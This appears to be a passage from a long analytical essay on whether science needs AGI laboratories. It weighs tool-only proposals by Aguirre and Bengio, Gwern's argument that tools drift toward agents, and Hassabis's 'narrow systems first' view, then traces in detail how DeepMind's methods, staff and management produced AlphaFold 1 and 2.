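A tool-only regime could let those people continue working on narrow systems, but it would lose whatever they might have discovered while pursuing general ones. Reuse is therefore a strong answer to the claim that AlphaFold's benefits depend on DeepMind continuing its AGI programme, but a weaker one to the worry that new methods will run out.

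### Research that nobody can plan

The best objection to funding useful tools directly is probably that funders can only do this for tools somebody has thought of.

However, if nobody can predict which research will prove useful, nobody can be confident that pursuing AGI will prove more useful than anything else. Unpredictability is a reason to support many kinds of open-ended research, including research on learning methods by people with no interest in AGI. The argument also suffers from a selection effect, because it relies on the one company that made AlphaFold, out of four that Aguirre names as founded to build AGI. A fair estimate of what such companies contribute to science would include all of them, along with any that failed.

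The harms of research are hard to predict too. Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, that people should proceed carefully when a possible harm is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown. They cite its use in geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, and in managing research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Biologists can accept limits on the most dangerous experiments and continue their other research, and Bengio and colleagues want something similar for AI.

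Waiting also harms people. Aguirre says that "almost everyone" will still enjoy the rewards of AGI if society waits until it is safe. But about 60 million people die each year, so more than a billion would die during a twenty-year delay. Most of them might have died anyway, since even a very capable system would need time to find and test treatments. Aguirre's argument for waiting is strongest if the delay is short or the risk of catastrophe is high, and people who expect neither have good reason to reject it.

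### From tools to agents

Even if tools could do most of what science needs, people may still want to turn them into agents. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only calculate, while humans approve and carry out every action, will be less intelligent and less economically valuable than systems that act on their own.

Part of the reason is that waiting for a person at each step adds time and expense. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape, but a drug company wants a drug. The company would get more from a system that chose a promising protein, obtained the structure, ordered an experiment and used the result to decide what to try next.

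Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, also thinks that acting makes a system more intelligent. He regards all problems as reinforcement-learning problems. Choosing which data to collect or which calculation to run next is an action that can turn out well or badly, so a system that makes these choices can learn to make them better, unlike one that waits for people to supply its data.

AlphaFold seems at first to be a counterexample, because it learned from a fixed archive, took no actions, and became much more capable between 2018 and 2024 without becoming an agent. This fits Bengio's view that a system can understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Gwern could say that the biologists who filled the archive had already supplied the agency by deciding which proteins to measure and how to crystallise them, and that researchers in a field with no such archive will be tempted to have a machine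 collect the data.

The pressure may also affect the systems around the tool. If general models start using AlphaFold, as Hassabis expects, AlphaFold will remain narrow but become part of a more autonomous system. A regulator who looked only at AlphaFold would miss that change.

Some of AGI's fiercest critics agree that there is pressure to move from tools towards agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the industry is interested in agents because they make commercial sense and users want them. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. Aguirre partly concedes this, saying that a large increase in a system's capability, generality or autonomy tends to increase the other two, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests, among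 other things, training systems that have little ability to plan ahead or that avoid answering questions about what to do.

Gwern's argument is a serious objection to relying on companies to stick to tools voluntarily. It is less clearly an objection to a law, since laws exist partly to stop people from doing profitable things that endanger others. But it does mean that keeping the law would require society to give up substantial benefits. If agents become much better at research than tools, those benefits will grow, and so will the temptation to cheat.

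### What the replies leave standing

These replies don't change the historical claim, and advocates of tools can accept it without weakening their case. The causal claim still holds in a weaker form, that DeepMind reached the result sooner, and its importance depends on how much sooner.

The practical claim that general-AI laboratories should be free to carry on is weaker, because the arguments about reuse and risk apply even if DeepMind was indispensable in 2020.

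Advocates of tool-only development still need an institution that would take on the next problem as difficult as protein structure. Aguirre proposes both a national programme of AI for science, run by American government agencies, and new public or non-profit developers. He acknowledges that the obstacle is institutional rather than technical, and that the world urgently needs working examples of AI development in the public interest.

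## Hassabis's middle position: narrow systems first, general AI slowly

Hassabis would also have liked AI to be developed in the public interest, but he wanted it to lead to AGI. In his ideal version, the best scientists would have built AGI together and slowly, on the model of CERN, while specialised programs like AlphaFold supplied cures and new materials. He thinks society could have had many of AI's benefits this way long before anyone finished AGI.

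### What Hassabis says he wanted

Hassabis's remark about leaving AI in the lab and doing more things like AlphaFold comes from a Guardian interview at DeepMind's London offices, which Crouse (2025), in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*, reported on 5 August. He added that DeepMind might have "cured cancer or something like that". (Clubic's *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA* attributes these words to a podcast of April 2026, but there the interviewer was reading them back to him.)

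Hassabis was already urging caution in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalls Hassabis telling him then that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". Hassabis compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realise that they are holding dangerous material. This is evidence that he worried about pace early on, but not that he already planned to put narrow systems first. That part of his position could still be hindsight from someone whom ChatGPT had overtaken.

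Hassabis set out the plan in the April 2026 podcast, an interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram. According to a third-party transcript on the website Versolexis, she asked what the field had gained and lost since ChatGPT. He replied that AGI may be the most transformative technology in human history, so he would have used the scientific method in the last stages of building it, with researchers making sure they understood each step before taking the next. He thought this might take one or two decades longer.

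That is a long time by his own forecasts. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him as seeing a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. He thinks the field is roughly on the schedule his co-founder Shane Legg predicted in 2010, which put AGI 20 years away. If the fast route reaches AGI in about 2030, the careful one would have reached it between 2040 and 2050.

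Under Hassabis's plan, people would not have to wait for AGI to get every benefit, which is a partial answer to the objection that some would die waiting. Developers could have built many systems like AlphaFold, and many companies like his drug-discovery firm Isomorphic Labs, while work on AGI continued. He mentions cures for cancer, new energy sources and new materials as possible results.

He adds that these narrow systems could "maybe" use the general algorithms that researchers were developing for AGI, without being general intelligences themselves. This is his most important remark for the dispute about AlphaFold, but the evidence for its exact wording is thin. Financial Express, in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer*, quotes the same passage but replaces the remark about algorithms with an ellipsis. The rest of the passage closely matches the transcript,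 so he very probably made the remark, but because he said only "maybe", it gives little support to an argument about where narrow tools come from.

### What this gives each side

Hassabis, then the head of a general-AI laboratory, made a large concession to advocates of tool-only development. If many useful tools could have arrived before AGI, slowing AGI down doesn't mean giving up those tools.

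The concession also seems to conflict with Hassabis's March 2026 essay, where he said that limitless clean energy and cures for poorly understood diseases would need general systems. A month later, he included new energy sources and cures for cancer among the things that narrow systems might have supplied. The two statements are compatible if he meant easier cancers and more modest sources of energy. But he doesn't say what narrow systems can't do, and the claim that the biggest breakthroughs need AGI depends on that.

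The point about algorithms favors defenders of the laboratories, because it supports the worry that new methods will run out if a government stops research aimed at AGI. Hassabis's plan continues general research, but more slowly and in a quieter setting, so it does not support a ban on that research.

Hassabis says he would have preferred a more cautious path than the one he has taken as a chief executive. His preference is probably sincere. Stating it is easy and makes him look responsible, but it also gives an argument to people who want to restrict his company's main project, which a purely self-interested executive would not do. He has no special knowledge, however, of whether the cautious plan would have cured cancer, so neither side should treat his word as strong evidence of that.

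### Jumper on narrow and general systems

John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 team, is more concerned with what kind of system is useful to scientists than with how AGI should arrive. Soon after winning the Nobel Prize, he said he hoped people would come to see AlphaFold as "just one of many, many" AI systems that mattered for biology, as Chemistry World reported in *AlphaFold developer says AI is just getting started in science*.

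He readily calls AlphaFold narrow. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), an interview he recorded before announcing his move to Anthropic, he describes it as a predictor of one experiment that used to take a year, not a model of the cell. He sees this narrowness as an advantage because his team could measure exactly how well the program reproduced that experiment.

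In the same interview, Jumper rejects a popular reading of the "bitter lesson", a maxim among AI researchers that general methods with plenty of computing power eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. He calls AlphaFold 2 "the opposite of that". His team designed a great deal of specialised machinery because it had a limited number of measured proteins to learn from. The team had built the first AlphaFold by wrapping protein-specific parts around an off-the-shelf image-recognition network, but for the second it designed the network itself around proteins.

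General research still supplied some of AlphaFold's parts, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But in a June 2025 lecture, available as InfoCaptor's *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, Jumper said that swapping the older kind of network for a transformer left the accuracy "about the same". The large gain came when his team combined ideas from the transformer with many of their own. He also said that one of the nice things about working in science was not caring whether the solution was AI.

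Hassabis's remark about general algorithms therefore applies only partly to AlphaFold. The team borrowed from general research, but according to Jumper, most of the improvement came from working on proteins. A defender of general-AI laboratories could argue that people trained in general methods made the specialised improvements, though that would be a claim about staff rather than algorithms.

Jumper nevertheless ended the lecture by saying that he expected very broad AI systems, rather than AI that transforms a few narrow areas of science. His reason seems to be that a system trained to do one thing extremely well picks up other abilities. On Google DeepMind's podcast in November 2025, he said that a model that is really good at a task "has to learn a lot of deep facts".

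AlphaFold 2 itself could do more than it was designed to do. DeepMind built it to predict the structures of single proteins and was still working on a version for several at once when it released the code. Two days later, a researcher named Yoshitaka Moriwaki reported that he had given the program two proteins joined by a stretch of filler to see whether they would stick together. Jumper says this turned out to be the best method in the world for predicting protein interactions. He thinks something similar happens in language models, which develop concepts and some forward planning because they can't predict text really well without them.

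AlphaFold's extra abilities stayed within molecular biology because its data contained nothing else, whereas a language model's spread further because it learns from text about almost everything. So Jumper's observation doesn't imply that narrow tools will turn into general ones by accident, though it does suggest that before releasing a tool, developers can't list everything it will be able to do. Jumper doesn't call for AGI to come slowly in either the lecture or the Machine Learning Street Talk interview.

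### Why events went differently

Hassabis blames a mistaken forecast as well as competition. He told Abram that he and his colleagues had thought AI would need one to three more breakthroughs before it could handle language, concepts and abstractions. Transformers with some reinforcement learning turned out to be enough.

DeepMind and the other leading laboratories were already experimenting with systems like ChatGPT before OpenAI released it. According to Hassabis, the researchers worked so closely with these systems that they mostly saw the faults, such as the tendency to make things up, and didn't realise that the public would find uses for them anyway. He believes OpenAI released ChatGPT as a kind of research experiment. The response surprised OpenAI as much as everyone else. A commercial race between the companies followed, and rivalry between the United States and China added to the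 pressure. In Infobae's *Demis Hassabis, CEO de Google DeepMind* (2026), he says the race makes scientific rigour hard to maintain.

Hassabis doesn't think the result is all bad. Faster progress also brings the good uses sooner. The public can try systems that are only three to six months behind the ones in the laboratories, and he thinks it's better for society to get used to AI in steps than to meet AGI all at once. He also says developers can't fully understand a system until millions of people have tested it, however good their own testing is.

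This last benefit is a serious problem for his plan. The CERN-like collaboration was supposed to understand each step before taking the next, and by his account a closed laboratory can't do that. He could reply that the collaboration would release weaker general systems for people to try, but that would bring back the products and customers he wanted to avoid. Releasing narrow systems instead wouldn't help much, because millions of people using AlphaFold would teach the collaboration very little about how a general system behaves.

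### Whether the plan could hold

Hassabis's position combines leaving AI "in the lab", which means not releasing it, with taking an extra decade or two to develop it. A company can easily do the first without the second by keeping its systems private and improving them as fast as it can. Outsiders would then know less about the systems and AGI would arrive no later, so the plan is an alternative to the race only if it slows development.

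DeepMind followed something like this plan until November 2022. It did general research, published narrow tools and held its language models back from the public. A single competing release, OpenAI's ChatGPT, was enough to end this. That is fairly good evidence that one company can't sustain the plan, even with a rich parent company.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, may have been part of the difficulty. 新智元's *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, says that DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to win back their independence from Alphabet. Their plan involved $5 billion, of which the investor Reid Hoffman promised $1 billion, and a board with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members. The talks ended in 2021, reportedly because AI had become too important to Google's search and cloud businesses. Much of the article is industry rumour,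 so its details may be unreliable. If the outline is right, the company paying for the general research wanted the main product more than a year before ChatGPT. The article also reports that since 5 August 2026 Hassabis has been DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and is no longer DeepMind's chief executive.

An AGI collaboration modelled on CERN would remove the owner, but it would have a harder task than CERN does. CERN's member states share the cost of a machine that none of them would readily build alone, and nobody can sell particle collisions to the public. Companies and governments badly want AGI, and a member who left the collaboration early with the results could profit enormously, so the collaboration could stay slow only if nobody outside it were free to go faster.

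Its members would also need to know how close they were to AGI. If they had agreed in 2018 to study language freely because everyone thought human-like fluency was several breakthroughs away, they would have reached one of the main abilities of a general system while believing they were doing preliminary research. Hassabis says something like this happened to DeepMind.

Some narrow systems also speed up the development of general AI. In the Abram interview Hassabis discusses AlphaTensor, DeepMind's program for finding faster ways to multiply matrices. He points out that making this operation even 5 per cent faster would save a great deal of the tens of billions that companies spend on training. He also praises AlphaChip, which designs computer chips, and wants to add AlphaGo's search methods to general models such as Gemini. A policy of "narrow systems first" that included these programs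 would help bring AGI closer. AlphaFold fits the policy much better, since knowing the shape of a protein doesn't make a language model cheaper to train.

The plan could still work, but it needs someone with authority over every serious developer. Hassabis asks for less. He told Abram that he would like the leading laboratories to cooperate internationally on safety with academics and government safety institutes. In June 2026 he warned of a "race to the bottom" and called for "smart regulation" that can keep up with the technology (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

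Under a binding cap on computing power, Hassabis's plan would look much like Aguirre's. Researchers could build narrow tools and go on studying general algorithms in small models, so the two plans might permit much the same work for the first ten years. They would differ most over when to lift the cap. Aguirre would keep it until someone had shown that AGI was safe. Hassabis's collaboration would decide for itself when it understood a step well enough to take the next one, and its members would have joined to build AGI.

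## What DeepMind's methods, people and management contributed

Hassabis's plan depends on people who want to build AGI producing useful narrow tools along the way. AlphaFold is the best evidence that they can, so it matters how much of AlphaFold came out of AGI research and how much DeepMind took from elsewhere. DeepMind described the first two versions in detail in *Nature*, and several team members have talked about how the team worked. These accounts let us trace most of the ingredients to a source, though it is harder to tell how much each one mattered.

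### The attempt to reuse AlphaGo

Jumper told Durrani that DeepMind used to hold a week-long hackathon every six months, in which staff could work on anything they liked. Richard Evans and a few colleagues searched for "grand challenges in biology", came across protein folding, and spent the week trying to train a program to play Foldit, the online folding game that Hassabis had heard about in 2009. Their experiment, combined with Hassabis's long-standing interest, became AlphaFold. This beginning is more haphazard than the methodical search for root node problems that DeepMind's leaders describe. Both accounts could be true, since Hassabis could have had the problem in mind for years before the hackathon started the work.

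Evans and his colleagues used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo. According to Kahn, Hassabis and the team at first expected to solve protein folding exactly as they had solved Go.

But much of AlphaGo's strength came from playing against itself. Its opponent was always about as good as it was, every game easily supplied fresh data, and the rules of Go determined who had won. Protein folding has no second player. "You're sort of playing against Nature," Hassabis told Kahn. A program that plays Foldit has to rely on the game's score, which comes from Rosetta, a program from David Baker's laboratory that estimates how plausible a shape is. Rosetta's estimates were far from perfect, so a program could in principle learn to score highly with shapes that real proteins never take.

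DeepMind also had an easier option than reinforcement learning, which is most useful when nobody can say what the right move is and the program gets feedback only later. Biologists had already put some 170,000 measured protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, so DeepMind switched to supervised learning, in which the program predicts a shape, compares it with the measured one and adjusts itself to reduce the error. In *Inside DeepMind's four-year mission to solve one of biology's greatest challenges* (Williams, 2020), Jumper explained that a protein isn't "an environment an algorithm interacts with" and that "we know what the answer is supposed to be".

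Jumper also said there are "ideas you can trace between AlphaFold and AlphaGo", since both use neural networks to recognise patterns. AlphaGo even began with supervised learning from games between human experts, as Hassabis recalls in his anniversary essay. But supervised learning was not a DeepMind speciality, and Kahn notes that most business applications of AI use it. AlphaFold did not use self-play, the most distinctive part of AlphaGo's method.

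### Finding contacts in related sequences

DeepMind's main clue to a protein's shape came from academic research on evolution, which works roughly like this:

1. Researchers take the protein they are interested in and search public databases for related sequences, such as versions of the same protein in other species.
2. They line the sequences up so that matching positions fall in the same column. The result is called a multiple sequence alignment.
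3. They look for pairs of columns that change together. Suppose that species with a large amino acid at position 20 nearly always have a small one at position 85, and the other way round.
4. The likeliest explanation is that positions 20 and 85 touch in the folded protein. A mutation that puts something larger at position 20 would leave too little room, so it tends to survive only alongside a change at position 85 that makes space. Biologists call this coevolution.
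5. A program then looks for a shape that brings the coevolving pairs together.

However, if position 20 touches 85, and 85 touches 140, then 20 and 140 may also change together without touching. Statisticians and biologists developed models that separate direct links from indirect ones, and several groups published such models between 2009 and 2012.

Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020) describe the first AlphaFold in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* and cite work on coevolution from as early as 1987. For every pair of positions in a protein, they fed 484 parameters from one of the statistical models into their neural network.

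Academic groups had also begun to combine coevolution with deep learning. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019) dates deep learning's first appearance at CASP to 2012. *Recent developments in deep learning applied to protein structure prediction* (Kandathil, Greener and Jones, 2019) says that deep networks had a significant impact at CASP12 in 2016, two years before DeepMind first entered. Kahn credits Jinbo Xu in Chicago with pioneering the use of deep learning on coevolution data.

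### AlphaFold 1

The core of the first AlphaFold was a network much like those that recognise objects in photographs. Senior and colleagues replaced the grid of pixels with a grid that had a row and a column for every amino acid in the protein. Each cell held information from the alignment about one pair of amino acids. For each pair, the network estimated how far apart the two would be in the folded protein, giving a probability for each of 64 distance ranges between 2 and 22 ångströms.

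Xu and his co-authors had published a similar network in 2017, which Senior and colleagues cite. It also treated pairs of amino acids as a two-dimensional grid, but predicted only whether each pair was in contact. DeepMind's network had 220 blocks of layers and worked in two dimensions throughout, whereas Xu's began with a one-dimensional stage.

One of DeepMind's main ideas was to predict distances between amino acids instead of contacts. Most programs treated two amino acids as touching if certain of their atoms were within 8 ångströms, and ignored everything else. Kohli told Kahn that deep learning specialists found it immediately obvious that a network would learn more from distances, because the network could express how uncertain it was. Many biologists found the idea odd because they cared about contact.

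Xu, however, had independently proposed something similar. Senior and colleagues also cite his 2012 paper, which used a neural network to predict distances, though without coevolution data. In 2018, Hou and colleagues at the University of Missouri entered a program that also predicted distances with deep networks. DeepMind's experts were therefore not alone in reaching the idea, though they may well have reached it faster because they knew deep learning so well.

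Once the network had predicted the distances, AlphaFold had to find a shape that fitted them. It gave each possible shape a penalty, to which each pair of amino acids added roughly minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network had assigned to the distance between them. A distance with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so a low total means that the shape agrees with most of the predictions. Senior and colleagues subtracted from this penalty what a network would predict if it knew only the protein's length. They also added a term for the angles along the chain and a term from Rosetta to stop atoms from overlapping.

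AlphaFold then reduced the penalty by gradient descent. It calculated how a small change in each angle would affect the total, adjusted all the angles at once to lower it, and repeated this hundreds of times from many starting points. The leading academic programs had instead changed short sections of the chain at random and kept the changes that improved their scores. DeepMind also used this older approach early in CASP13 and began using gradient descent partway through the contest.

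Senior and colleagues tested how much each part contributed. They scored predicted shapes from 0 to 1 by similarity to the real ones, and the full system averaged about 0.64. Without the distance predictions the average fell to 0.27, but removing any other part they tested made little difference. They also merged neighbouring distance ranges, of which AlphaFold used 64, and accuracy suffered only when fewer than six were left. So AlphaFold benefited from more information than whether two amino acids touched, but it needed far fewer than 64 ranges.

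None of this took unusual computing power. DeepMind trained the network on 29,427 sections of known proteins, and each run took about five days on eight graphics processors, which many university departments could have afforded. DeepMind's advantage in 2018 seems to have come from careful engineering of an approach that several other groups were also pursuing, and hardly any of it came from AlphaGo.

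### AlphaFold 2

After CASP13, the DeepMind team, which Jumper now led, started again instead of improving the program that had won. In AlphaFold 1, separate parts predicted distances and angles, and a conventional program turned them into a shape. In AlphaFold 2, a single network takes in the sequences and produces the position of every atom except hydrogen. The team could therefore train the whole network on errors in the final shape.

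*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with two stages. The first stage consists of 48 blocks in a row, each called an Evoformer. Each block works on two tables. One holds the alignment, with a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the protein. The other has a cell for each pair of positions, which the network uses to build up a description of how the two are related in space.

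Earlier programs reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs and then discarded it. AlphaFold 2 keeps the alignment and refines it alongside the table of pairs, which *How the technologies behind self-driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL-E2 are changing structural biology*, a later review, counts as a novelty. The network can use evolutionary evidence to revise its estimate of the protein's shape, and can reinterpret that evidence as the estimate improves. The team also stopped supplying explicit data about which pairs had coevolved. "Instead of providing more information, we actually provided less," Jumper told Kahn.

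The Evoformer relies heavily on attention, a mechanism that calculates how much weight to give every other item in a set when updating each one. The items are pieces of text in a language model, while in AlphaFold 2 they include amino acids and pairs of amino acids. This lets the model use information from one position in the chain when processing another hundreds of places away.

Jumper's team adapted attention to geometry. If amino acid A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The Evoformer therefore updates its information about A and C using the other two sides of the triangle, A–B and B–C, for every possible B. This makes a consistent set of distances much easier to learn, though it doesn't guarantee one. The team had two versions of this update, one based on attention and one based on multiplication, which needs less computation. The network was highly accurate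 with either version and more accurate with both.

The second stage, the structure module, turns the tables into a three-dimensional shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid object with a position and an orientation. All of them start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them over several rounds. It mostly ignores the links that join the amino acids in a real protein, so it can correct one part without moving the rest. At the end, a conventional physics program removes impossible bond angles, but according to Jumper and colleagues this makes the predictions no more accurate.

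The structure module also has its own form of attention, which gives equivalent results however the whole protein is turned or shifted. A network without this property would have to learn from examples that turning or shifting a protein doesn't change its structure.

AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back into the network and repeats both stages, which the team calls recycling. To see how a prediction develops, Jumper and colleagues reconstructed the network's predicted shape after every Evoformer block, 192 times over four passes. For some proteins, the network settled on the right fold within the first few layers. For a difficult coronavirus protein called ORF8, it kept rearranging the parts almost to the end.

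In his Nobel slides, Hassabis presents search as what DeepMind's work on Go and on molecules has in common. That description fits AlphaFold 1 quite well, because the program learned a model of the problem and then used it to look for the best shape. It fits AlphaFold 2 less well, because AlphaGo compared possible continuations, whereas the closest AlphaFold 2 comes to search is repeatedly revising a single answer.

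### Where the ideas in AlphaFold 2 came from

Many of AlphaFold 2's parts clearly come from general deep learning research. A team at Google, outside DeepMind, introduced the transformer in 2017. Jumper and colleagues hid random pieces of the alignment during training and made the network fill them in, an exercise they took from Google's language model BERT. They relate recycling to earlier work in computer vision.

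The team also adapted a method from computer vision to get more out of the limited number of structures in the Protein Data Bank. They trained an initial network, used it to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences whose shapes nobody had measured, and kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking three-quarters of its examples from these predictions and a quarter from the Protein Data Bank. This considerably improved accuracy.

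Other researchers had published all these techniques, so DeepMind's rivals could have used them too. This matters to the dispute because "general deep learning research" includes much more than the work of laboratories that want to build AGI. The image-recognition design behind AlphaFold 1, for example, came from Microsoft researchers.

Academic researchers had also tried going straight from sequence to coordinates before DeepMind made the idea work. Jumper and colleagues cite several attempts, including a 2019 program by the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, but none had matched the accuracy of traditional methods.

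To find out why AlphaFold 2 worked, Jumper and colleagues ran ablations, in which they removed or replaced one component at a time, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy. They tested the retrained networks on 87 protein sections from CASP14 and 2,261 more recent entries in the Protein Data Bank. They conclude that a variety of mechanisms contributed, so AlphaFold 2's success didn't come from a single technique that another group had missed.

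Ablations can be misleading, though, as another of the team's tests shows. AlphaFold 2 looks for related sequences in several databases, two of which contain large numbers of sequences from microbes in soil, seawater and other environments. Removing one of these two from the search lowered average accuracy on CASP14 by 0.4 GDT points, and removing only the other lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Testing them only one at a time would have suggested that neither mattered much, because each largely made up for the loss of the other.

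The same problem affects any attempt to divide the credit for AlphaFold, because contributions that depend on one another, or that can replace one another, don't add up to 100 per cent. AlphaFold 2 needed the public archives, but they weren't enough on their own, since they had existed for years before it was built. It therefore makes little sense to assign either of them a percentage of the result.

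Jumper has nevertheless tried to quantify his team's design work. He cites a later analysis by AlQuraishi, which found that AlphaFold 2 could outperform AlphaFold 1 with only 1 per cent of the training data. Jumper told Durrani that designing the network around proteins was therefore worth about 100 times as much data. But the comparison covers everything that changed between the two programs, including attention and recycling, which had roots in other fields. It shows that the new design as a whole was extremely valuable, but not that its protein-specific parts were.

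Jumper and colleagues built facts about geometry into AlphaFold 2's network but left out most hand-written rules about chemistry. For instance, the network has no formula for scoring hydrogen bonds, which help hold proteins together, but it predicts them well because it learned them from the data. Deciding what to build in and what to leave out took knowledge of both proteins and deep learning.

### Computing power

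DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's specialised AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). The main stage took about a week, and a second stage with longer stretches of protein took about four more days. Kahn compares the hardware to between 100 and 200 powerful graphics processors. A single university group would have struggled to get that much computing power, but a national computing centre could have provided it.

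However, eleven days is the time for one run. The team had to train one network to generate the extra examples and another to learn from them, which probably explains why DeepMind told Kahn that training took "a few weeks". Neither figure includes two years of experiments, many of which failed. A group that had to apply for computing time before each experiment would have tried fewer ideas, so ready access to the chips probably helped the team more than the final run suggests.

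DeepMind could use the chips because Google owned it. A defender of general-AI laboratories can point out that Google became interested in DeepMind because of its Atari-playing programs, which came out of its AGI research. On that view, the AGI research indirectly gave DeepMind access to the chips. But Google could equally have given the same chips to a team with no interest in AGI.

### Who built AlphaFold

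DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold papers share few authors, though we might expect the same people to have built both if AlphaFold grew out of AlphaGo. The two main AlphaGo papers, published in *Nature* in 2016 and 2017, have 27 authors between them. Five of the 27 are also among the 19 listed on the 2020 AlphaFold 1 paper: David Silver, Laurent Sifre, Karen Simonyan, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis. Only Silver, Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis are among the 34 listed on the 2021 AlphaFold 2 paper.

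Their roles changed as well. Sifre and Simonyan helped design and build AlphaFold 1, and Sifre was one of five authors who shared the leading credit. Silver, who had led the AlphaGo team, gave advice, as did Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis. For AlphaFold 2, Hassabis led the research with Jumper, while Kavukcuoglu helped manage it and, like Silver, gave technical advice. No one named on either AlphaGo paper was among those who developed the new network. Jumper, Evans and Andrew Senior, who aren't named on those papers, had the idea of training it as a single piece.

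Counting authors somewhat understates the connection. Oriol Vinyals, who led DeepMind's project on the video game StarCraft, helped develop AlphaFold 2's network, and an author list doesn't show shared software or informal conversations. Still, the overlap is small and consists mostly of senior people who advised or managed.

DeepMind began work on AlphaFold with about half a dozen machine-learning researchers and engineers. "It's part of our philosophy that we start with generalists," Hassabis told Kahn. He said DeepMind had former physicists and biologists "just lying around", and that it never knew when their old expertise would become useful. Jumper told Williams that when he joined in 2017 he was one of only two people on the project with a background in biology. Few of the others knew in any detail what a protein was, and he wondered whether he should even try to teach them. He found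 that after a year or more of treating proteins as a computing problem, they had mostly become structural biologists anyway.

Jumper was a specialist. After a master's degree in theoretical physics at Cambridge, he spent three years at D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory that a hedge-fund billionaire founded to simulate molecules. He then took a doctorate at the University of Chicago with Tobin Sosnick and Karl Freed, known for their work on how proteins fold. He chose their group partly because it combined computation with laboratory experiments, and he wanted to understand what experimentalists do.

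Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, who has a doctorate in computational biology from Oxford, prepared the sets of proteins on which the team tested AlphaFold 2. In November 2019 she saw results so good that she felt sick. She assumed that she had let some proteins from the training data slip into the test, and that the program was only repeating answers it had been trained on. She and her colleagues spent several days looking for the error and found none. Without this work, the team could not have known whether the program had really improved.

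DeepMind also had help from outside. David Jones, of University College London and the Francis Crick Institute, advised the team on AlphaFold 1 and co-wrote the paper on it. He had worked on the problem for many years and had developed several of the contact-prediction methods that Senior and colleagues cite. His own academic group also competed against DeepMind at CASP13. *Prediction of interresidue contacts with DeepMetaPSICOV in CASP13* (Kandathil, Greener and Jones, 2019) describes the deep network it entered. For AlphaFold 2, Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University created one of the two databases of environmental sequences. It covers more than two billion proteins, and because it was public, several other CASP teams used it too.

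The order of events gives some support to the view that specialists made the difference. A team of mostly generalists, with an academic adviser, produced a program that resembled what academics were building, and the leap came after Jumper, a protein physicist, took charge. But Jumper was already a leading author on the 2020 paper, and the team also grew and gained two more years of experience. Most of the people who worked under him still came from physics and computer science. A team of biologists might never have come up with the Evoformer, but a team without any would have found it hard to know which facts about proteins to build into it.

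It is also unclear whether the ambition to build AGI attracted the generalists. It plausibly did, since DeepMind was one of very few places where people could work openly towards AGI in the early 2010s. But Williams mentions that DeepMind had a reputation for offering new PhDs starting salaries of £250,000, which would attract talented people to almost any project. Jumper told Kahn that he applied because he heard a rumour that DeepMind was interested in proteins.

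### How DeepMind ran the project

DeepMind gave the AlphaFold team one measurable goal, accuracy that would be useful to experimentalists, and CASP provided a score and a deadline every two years. In The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, Kohli described setting such goals as a general policy. He said DeepMind had concentrated on grand challenges for nine years, with "a concrete goal every project is focused on".

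A measurable goal can encourage a team to settle for first place. Jumper told Williams that winning wasn't enough, because "it's not our goal to be good in a relative sense". This helps explain why DeepMind discarded AlphaFold 1, which had just come first. The decision was risky, and for the first three months nothing the team tried was better than the old program. Jumper told Kahn that the team was "starting to really panic". After six months the new program was clearly ahead.

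The pattern continued for two years. DeepMind planned in six-month cycles, and Jumper recalls that each began with about three months of flat results, followed by rapid progress and then another plateau. Hassabis had seen the same thing in the Go and StarCraft projects, and he handled it by alternating between what he calls "strike mode" and "creative mode". In strike mode, he pushes a team to get as much performance as possible out of its existing system. When the gains stop, he switches to creative mode, in which people try odd ideas and he accepts that results may get worse for a while.

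The team grew to about 20 people during this time. Several of them could work on the same program full-time for years, while Alphabet covered DeepMind's losses. They shared one program and one set of tests, so one person's improvement was immediately available to the rest. University laboratories can work like this, but they depend on students and junior researchers who need publications of their own and usually leave after a few years.

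Outside criticism was useful too. In March 2020 DeepMind released predictions for several coronavirus proteins. A few weeks later, a computational biologist wrote to the team that one prediction was the best model of that protein they had seen, but that it was wrong in three ways, based on a 2006 paper. The team spent a frantic month trying to make AlphaFold 2 agree with the older research and could not. The original experiments turned out to be sound, but researchers had misinterpreted them, and nearly all of the prediction was right. According to Jumper, this was when the team understood how good its program was.

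Most of this evidence comes from interviews that Jumper and Hassabis gave around the time of their success. Successful managers tend to credit their methods, and nobody has compared AlphaFold with a similar project that Hassabis ran differently. But the main facts have independent support. The 2021 paper describes an entirely new design, so the team did start again, and it did grow while doing so.

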